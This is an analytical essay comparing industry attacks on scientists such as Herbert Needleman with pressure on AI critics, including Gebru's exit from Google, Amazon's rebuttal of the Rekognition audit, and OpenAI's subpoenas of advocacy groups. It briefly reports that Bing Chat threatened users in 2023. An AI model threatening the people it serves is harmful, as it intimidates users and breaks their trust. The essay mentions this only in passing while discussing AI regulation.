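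The documents on lead that the historians describe concern the paint trade decades earlier, so they can't show who was behind the misconduct complaint against Needleman. He suspected that a local steel firm he had testified against and an official he had displeased had pushed the university to continue the case, but he offered no documents to support this.

Markowitz and Rosner returned to the case in *Lead Wars* (2013) as part of a longer history. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, lead companies hired a public relations firm to influence newspaper stories, which portrayed Needleman as part of a leftist plot to raise spending on housing. If that is right, the companies were attacking his reputation as well as his statistics, whether or not they were behind the complaint.

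The book argues more broadly that the government repeatedly protected lead businesses at children's expense, even after officials accepted that the problem was real. In 1990 the health department drew up a plan to remove lead from the nation's homes over fifteen years for $33 billion. The lead industry, landlords, estate agents and insurers opposed it, and the government shelved it. The EPA then paid for a study in Baltimore that compared cheaper repairs, capped at $1,650, $3,500 and $7,000 a home, in houses where small children lived. Some of the children's blood lead rose sharply. By then the obstacle was the cost of removing the paint, so manufactured doubt can't explain this part of the story.

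These writers' accounts of Needleman's case need some correction. In their introduction to the interview, Rosner and Markowitz call the attacks a classic example of industry trying to shape science, and state that neither the government nor the university found grounds to question his integrity or his results. They leave out the federal finding that he had misrepresented details of his procedures. Needleman was more open than they were, and said he had at first required three of a child's four tooth samples to agree, found that this excluded too many children, and relaxed the rule partway through. He had not made the change clear in the paper, and he had also misreported the range of lead levels in his comparison group. He maintained that the change had not affected the results. The change would be harmless if he made it without looking at the IQ scores, but it is hard to reconcile with his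 earlier claim that he had fixed his criteria before the study began.

Some retellings are wrong. The abstract of the Portuguese translation states that Needleman lost his job at Harvard after the lead industry sued him for misconduct. He was already at Pittsburgh when the complaint arrived, it was not a lawsuit, and he kept his post. Monforton (2017) quotes a frequent collaborator, Philip Landrigan, as saying that the only people who did not accept Needleman's findings were on the lead industry's payroll. But the EPA's expert panel did not accept them in 1983.

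### The subpoenas over *Deceit and Denial*

The historians soon came under attack themselves. A former chemical worker with liver cancer had sued several companies in Mississippi, and Markowitz was to be an expert witness for him. In 2004 lawyers for the chemical companies subpoenaed the book's two publishers and five of the eight scholars who had reviewed the manuscript. The reviewers had to hand over their notes and correspondence and answer questions under oath.

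The evidence for this is good. For his article *Cancer, Chemicals and History* in The Nation, Jon Wiener interviewed two of the reviewers, discussed the episode with the director of the University of California Press, and quoted from one subpoena. At the depositions, lawyers for fifteen companies asked whether the reviewers had checked the more than 1,200 footnotes, which university presses don't expect reviewers to do. Markowitz's own deposition lasted five and a half days.

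The companies also hired Philip Scranton, a business historian at Rutgers, who wrote a 41-page report accusing Markowitz of repeatedly violating the American Historical Association's standards. One of his charges was that Markowitz had suggested reviewers and knew who they were, although authors commonly suggest reviewers. The association's vice president for research told Wiener that he saw no violation in the book. He thought Scranton was entitled to disagree with the interpretation but should be embarrassed to call it an ethical breach.

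The companies had a legitimate interest in testing an expert who based his testimony on his book. A law professor told Wiener that resisting the subpoenas would have been useless, because courts recognise no privilege for peer review. But the reviewers were not witnesses, and questioning them about footnotes could reveal little about what the companies knew in 1973. The case closely resembles Needleman's, because both researchers were expert witnesses against companies facing large claims, and both times the opposing experts turned a dispute about method into a charge of dishonesty.

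### From single cases to a pattern

According to Watson and colleagues, *The messenger under attack* (Deyo, Psaty and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1997) describes how people with a financial interest in a treatment attack researchers through misconduct allegations, the press, administrative complaints and the courts. In one documented case, a trial lawyer sponsored a workshop that promoted misconduct allegations as a weapon against unwelcome findings. This case is better evidence than another story of a cleared scientist because it shows someone recommending the tactic.

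In *The Case of Deborah Rice*, Needleman (2008) extends the pattern to the choice of government advisers. He describes how the EPA appointed Rice, a toxicologist for the state of Maine, to chair an outside panel on deca, a fire retardant. The panel submitted its report in February 2007. In May the American Chemistry Council, a trade group, wrote to the agency that Rice might not be impartial, partly because she had urged Maine's legislature to phase out deca. The EPA removed her, deleted her comments and reissued the report with a note that it contained comments from only four of the five reviewers.

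Needleman disclosed that Rice was an old friend, and he made the case sound simpler than it was. The objection to her was that she had taken a public position on the question the panel was considering. That was a reasonable objection, though nobody accused her of misconduct, and Needleman had objected to two members of his own hearing board over weaker ties. His better argument, which he took from Representative John Dingell, was that the EPA was inconsistent. It routinely used chemical industry employees as reviewers, while the trade group had not alleged that Rice had any financial interest. Erasing her comments also went well beyond replacing her as chair.

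Reed and colleagues, most of them at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, used such cases to list the ways companies harass scientists. They write that companies accuse scientists of misconduct or attack their credibility, threaten their careers or finances (sometimes with lawsuits), and abuse subpoenas and public records requests. Their example is Monsanto. After a World Health Organization agency classed the weedkiller glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015, the company used records requests against scientists on the panel and worked with members of Congress to threaten the agency's American funding.

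The list helps readers recognise a campaign, but neither it nor Brian Martin's distinction between debate and pressure can show whether a particular accusation is unfair. Public records requests, for instance, sometimes uncover hidden payments.

### The selection problem and James Enstrom

These writers mostly chose cases in which the accused scientist was innocent, which makes the pattern look more reliable than it may be. Suppose critics with industry ties made 100 accusations and 60 were sound. A book about harassment would draw its examples from the other 40, so its readers would read only about innocent scientists. Such examples can show that companies use accusations to attack scientists, but not how often the accusations are baseless. To find that out, someone would have to list every complaint, sound or not, and who paid the accuser. The high share of federal cases that end in clearance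 doesn't help much, because it covers accusers of every kind.

A broader search for victims has the same limit. *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food spaces* (Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues, 2024) reviewed three fields at once, but it too started from reports of intimidation.

James Enstrom, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes himself in much the same terms Needleman used for himself. In 2003 he and Geoffrey Kabat published a study in the *British Medical Journal* that followed Californians from 1960 to 1998 and found no significant link between second-hand smoke and deaths from tobacco-related disease. The American Cancer Society, which had begun the study and given him the data, called it "neither reliable nor independent". In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* (2007), Enstrom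 accused his critics of "scientific McCarthyism" and compared their field to Soviet pseudoscience under Trofim Lysenko.

His early funding came from a state research programme paid for by a cigarette tax. When that funding ended, he finished the work with money from the Center for Indoor Air Research, which tobacco companies largely funded. He disclosed this in the paper and said he could not get equivalent funds elsewhere.

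The society's main scientific objection was that the study could not separate exposed people from unexposed ones. It classed people by whether they were married to a smoker, at a time when tobacco smoke was nearly everywhere. Enstrom answered with a 1999 survey in which 43.5% of men and 61.7% of women who had never smoked, and whose spouses had never smoked, reported no regular exposure. This shows that exposure varied, but over half the men and more than a third of the women in the supposedly unexposed group did not report being free of regular exposure. Mixing exposed people into the comparison group tends to hide a real effect. Needleman had turned from blood tests to teeth to avoid a similar problem.

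Some of Enstrom's complaints about his treatment are reasonable. He writes that opponents held a press conference before they could have read the full paper, and that only about 3% of the more than 150 online responses referred to its data. The journal's editor, Richard Smith, defended publishing the paper, writing that "it would be antiscience to suppress systematically one source of research".

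Enstrom's story therefore shares much of what makes Needleman's persuasive. Both men published in leading medical journals after peer review, faced organised opponents who publicly questioned their honesty, and believed that politics or money drove the attacks. Neither journal retracted the paper. Readers cannot tell from these facts which scientist was right about the harm.

Companies with a stake in the result helped pay for Enstrom's study, whereas in Needleman's case the lead industry funded one of his accusers, Ernhart. Enstrom mainly describes press statements, letters and public criticism, while Needleman had to defend himself in a formal misconduct case. But industry funding doesn't prove that either Enstrom's study or Ernhart's criticisms were wrong.

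The clearest difference is that later studies with different children and better measurements supported Needleman, while the wider research on second-hand smoke went against Enstrom. Jonathan Samet, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, made the point about Enstrom in 2003, calling his work "one very flawed study" that contradicted a great deal of evidence. Someone judging Needleman in 1983 had much less other evidence, and would have had to examine how he selected the children and analysed their scores.

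## Pressure on AI researchers and how far the case resembles it

Writers who compare AI companies with earlier industries usually choose tobacco, though some add oil or pharmaceuticals and, occasionally, leaded petrol. They rarely mention Needleman, so the parallel between his case and those of AI critics (researchers, employees or campaigners whose findings or proposals are unwelcome to AI companies) is mostly implicit. His case would be most relevant to how companies treat individual opponents, but the tobacco comparison is mainly about how they shape research and delay regulation.

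### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla made an early version of the argument in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They listed four things that tobacco companies gained by funding universities: a better public image, influence over university decisions, influence over what scientists studied, and friendly academics to call on later. They then looked for the same benefits in the technology industry. At Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, they found 33 computer scientists who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish. Nineteen of them (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Thirty-two of the 33 had some financial tie, counting graduate funding and past jobs, including internships.

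The figures show that researchers who study the industry's ethics depend heavily on its money. The share with direct funding among all AI faculty at the four universities was also 58% (48 of 83), so the figures don't show that companies singled those researchers out.

The paper's tobacco examples include attacks on individuals. Cigarette companies threatened to take out advertisements pointing out the flaws in studies they disliked, and two of them worked with politicians to cut off federal funding for a scientist named Glantz. The closest technology example is milder, with leaked documents showing that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

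Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to distort research. They point out that the tobacco companies' intentions became known only through litigation, as the lead-paint makers' did. They also admit to choosing tobacco as their comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway them. Dislike of cigarette companies is not evidence about AI companies, though the comparison may be a good way to get people's attention.

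Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry mainly about delay. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted biased science and insisted that the evidence was too weak to act on. To illustrate this, they print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the source. One is from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress opposing an AI bill in 2024, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The quotations sound alike, but people also use much the same words to ask for more evidence when there really isn't enough.

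Casper and colleagues' better argument is that if companies hold the evidence and regulators must wait for evidence before requiring disclosure, the evidence may never appear. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce information, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

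Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to catalogue the tactics. Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the bodies that oversee it to serve its interests. The team listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, hiring former officials and retaliation, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Two people labelled each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, partly agreed on 44 and agreed on none for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. In one case, an annotator had labelled a French AI company's partnership with a German defence firm as economic coercion of a government, and the team dropped the label.

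The count depended heavily on the choice of articles. Researchers interested in the subject had collected the first 25, and lobbying appeared in 40% of them. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters stories around three AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act, and lobbying appeared in 3% of them. Birhane and colleagues say they were not measuring how much capture occurs.

Their study offers little on cases like Needleman's. It gives no separate count for retaliation, and that category covers whistleblowers and regulators, so an attack on an outside scientist would have to be counted elsewhere, perhaps under media campaigns against a specific person. In their introduction they write that the industry has retaliated against civil society groups, researchers and lawmakers, but the two news stories they cite are about decisions by the United States government to refuse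 visas to campaigners and tighten checks on visa applicants.

### Amazon's answer to an audit

In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published *Actionable Auditing*, a test of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from six African and European countries. Rekognition, which Amazon was selling to police forces at the time, made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

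Matt Wood, an executive in Amazon's cloud business, called the findings misleading. He wrote that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which estimates attributes such as sex, while the police would use facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. He also said that the researchers had used an outdated version of the software and that Amazon recommended a 99% confidence threshold for police work.

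Wood's distinction is valid, and the audit could not show how often Rekognition would pick out the wrong suspect, but that did not make the 31% figure wrong. Dozens of AI researchers signed an open letter defending the audit. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested 189 recognition algorithms and found that many produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces. Amazon had not submitted its own algorithm, so the results supported the general concern but did not show whether Rekognition had the same problem. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules.

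Amazon disputed the method in public, where the researchers could answer. That is ordinary scientific debate, even though the company had a lot of money at stake and could reach more people. Ernhart's published criticisms of Needleman in 1981 were also ordinary scientific debate.

### Critics inside the companies

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb the biases of their training text and can mislead readers with fluent but meaningless text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru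 says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the authors had sent the paper for internal approval a day before the deadline and had ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. Reviewers often complain about missing references, but the usual remedy is to add them. The leaked instructions about tone also make it harder to believe that Google's internal review was purely scientific. A conference accepted the paper after its own peer review and published it in March 2021. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised to staff for the doubts Timnit Gebru's departure had raised and promised to examine what had happened, but he did not concede that the company had dismissed her.

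OpenAI put a different kind of pressure on departing staff. Its exit paperwork included non-disparagement terms, and those who refused to sign risked losing their equity in the company. In *OpenAI #15*, a blog post sharply critical of OpenAI, thezvi credits the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with exposing this and OpenAI with moving quickly to fix it. A promise of silence is in one way more effective than a misconduct charge, because nobody outside the company learns that a criticism was suppressed.

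### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued to stop the company's conversion to a for-profit business. In 2025 OpenAI used that lawsuit to subpoena groups that had also criticised the conversion. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven. One was Encode, a policy group with three employees that had worked on SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency and whistleblowers. A sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. Another was the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee.

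Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly posted the text of the Encode subpoena to defend the company. It contained nine requests. Most concerned links with Musk or with Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid for OpenAI. Three were much broader, seeking the name of every Encode funder with dates and amounts, all documents about OpenAI's own governance and structure, and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin called this intimidation. Encode objected to handing over its private communications, and Calvin wrote that OpenAI never replied.

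Kwon answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, that its funding was not fully disclosed, and that subpoenas are routine in litigation. He wrote that the word "all" was standard opening language, which lawyers on both sides negotiate down. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only offered comments on making the bill consistent with other rules. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that OpenAI's policy unit did lobby against the bill, preferring uniform federal rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, as saying the purpose of the subpoenas was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations".

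If it mattered that the lead industry funded Ernhart, then OpenAI's question about money was fair. Google once dismissed a critical group's work because Oracle, a competitor, had paid for it, and Abdalla and Abdalla noted the irony that Google's reasoning matched their own view of industry funding. But OpenAI could have got its answer from the narrower requests. Johnston told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, that he would not have minded a question about Musk, and that public filings showed his group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. According to Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, Encode's brief already described its funding. Page also named three recipients, including the Midas Project, that had filed no brief in the case, so Kwon's reason for subpoenaing Encode did not apply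 to them. The request about SB 53 is the hardest to justify, because OpenAI asked for the private messages of the bill's supporters while legislators were still debating it.

None of this proves that OpenAI meant to punish its critics. Its lawyers may have asked for everything they could think of, as aggressive lawyers do. thezvi finds this explanation hard to reconcile with Kwon's defence of the requests after they became public. The strongest criticism from inside the company came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

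In August 2025 a magistrate judge who had allowed discovery on Musk's takeover plans said the court was reconsidering that decision after seeing the scope of the discovery. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the judge blocked further discovery on the bid for the time being. Calvin fairly described this as a rebuke to OpenAI, but the court never quite addressed whether the company could subpoena the nonprofits. Kwon later wrote that discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

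The dispute still caused problems for the groups. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute. Field also reports that complying in full would have given OpenAI records of confidential conversations with its former employees. People deciding whether to talk to a watchdog group would presumably consider that risk.

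### Likenesses and differences

| Case | Who acted | Means | Who judged | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needleman, 1990–1994 | Two psychologists and a law firm, all with lead-industry ties | Misconduct complaint to his funder | University board, then a federal office | No finding of misconduct; he had to correct errors and kept his post |
| Audit of Rekognition, 2019 | Amazon | Public rebuttal | Other researchers, informally | The audit stood; Amazon later paused police use |
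| Gebru, 2020 | Google, her employer | Internal review and loss of her job | Google | The paper appeared; she did not return |
| Exit agreements, exposed 2024 | OpenAI | Non-disparagement terms tied to equity | Nobody outside | OpenAI changed course after publicity |
| Nonprofits, 2025 | OpenAI | Subpoenas in a lawsuit against someone else | A judge, only indirectly | Legal and insurance costs; the groups kept campaigning |

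No AI company in these cases filed a formal misconduct complaint, which was the central event in Needleman's case. OpenAI's subpoenas look more like the chemical companies' treatment of Markowitz and Rosner, whose manuscript reviewers had to hand over their correspondence for a lawsuit in which the reviewers were not witnesses. But the chemical companies at least wanted to test an expert's book, whereas OpenAI asked campaigners about their funders and lobbying.

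The AI critics faced no complaint, so they were spared an ordeal like Needleman's, but they also never got verdicts like those he eventually received. No independent body has decided whether Google dismissed Gebru because of her paper's conclusions, or whether OpenAI chose its targets for their views. Retaliation means acting against people because of what they found or advocated, and in both cases that motive is still an allegation.

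The cases also differ in who seeks access to whose data. Ernhart and Scarr needed a court's help to see Needleman's printouts, and their suspicion came partly from his earlier refusals. AI researchers more often want access to something the company has. Abdalla and Abdalla call critical work nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they guard as trade secrets. That is a little strong, since Raji and Buolamwini needed only a public service and a set of photographs. Still, they could measure the errors but not find their causes, and Amazon could reply that it had since changed the product, which Needleman's critics could not say about the children's teeth he studied.

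The two cases also differ in the employer's interests. Needleman's university investigated him, but it had no product to protect from his findings. Google did, and it also employed Gebru, reviewed her work and judged the dispute. Companies may reasonably decide what is published under their name, but readers should then treat company research as work the company was willing to release. They should have treated lead research in the 1950s in roughly the same way.

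Encode and the Midas Project are campaigners, and others can't replicate a campaign for a law as they can a scientific finding. Pressure on them threatens free speech and the privacy of their sources more than the scientific record. SB 53 could be a poor law even if all its supporters were sincere, independently funded and badly treated.

The comparison is hardest to make for forecasts. Needleman claimed that lead had already harmed particular children, and other researchers could test other children. Some AI critics warn of disasters that have not happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their book *AI Snake Oil*, call it meaningless to put a probability on such risks, because there is no past data to calibrate it. Casper and colleagues reply with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times without disaster before it exploded, a record that lulled engineers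 into neglecting warnings. The example is a sound reason to take a warning seriously before harm occurs, but it doesn't help anyone tell a correct warning from a mistaken one, whereas later studies made it possible to judge Needleman's.

### Objections to the comparison

Unlike the lead industry, AI companies publicise some of the dangers of their own technology. TechCrunch notes that OpenAI's safety researchers often publish reports on the risks of AI systems. In 2026 AI firms published an open letter asking the government for urgent action. A critic quoted by Common Dreams called this hypocrisy, arguing that a threat serious enough for urgent action also warrants binding rules and independent oversight. He has a point about the remedy, but companies that announce a danger are not manufacturing doubt about it. They may cast doubt on other harms, or on whether a particular law would help,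 and each such claim needs checking separately.

The critics also disagree about which risks are exaggerated. Birhane and colleagues count it as capture when someone promotes AI's capabilities on the basis of speculation or plays down its risks. By that standard, a company could be guilty of capture for warning of extremely powerful future systems or for calling such warnings speculative. Casper and colleagues are more worried about officials ignoring dangers that have no precedent. If "the critics" include both groups, no company could satisfy them all, and some of the criticisms a company disputes will be wrong.

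Challenges to a researcher's data are sometimes justified. In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper on more than 1,000 scientists at a materials company. It reported that those given an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two prominent MIT economists praised the paper, but they took the matter to the university after a computer scientist asked them questions about the data that they could not answer. In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal.

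The challenge concerned whether the data were what the author claimed, a more basic question than which variables belong in a model. The paper's headline result was also good news for AI companies, so nobody could easily dismiss the doubts as an industry attack. If the same student had reported that AI made scientists much less productive, and someone with a grant from an AI company had raised the same questions, many people would have compared the student to Needleman, even though the questions would have been just as good. MIT cited student privacy and published none of its reasoning, so outsiders have to trust its conclusion. They did not have to do so in Needleman's case, because his hearing was open.
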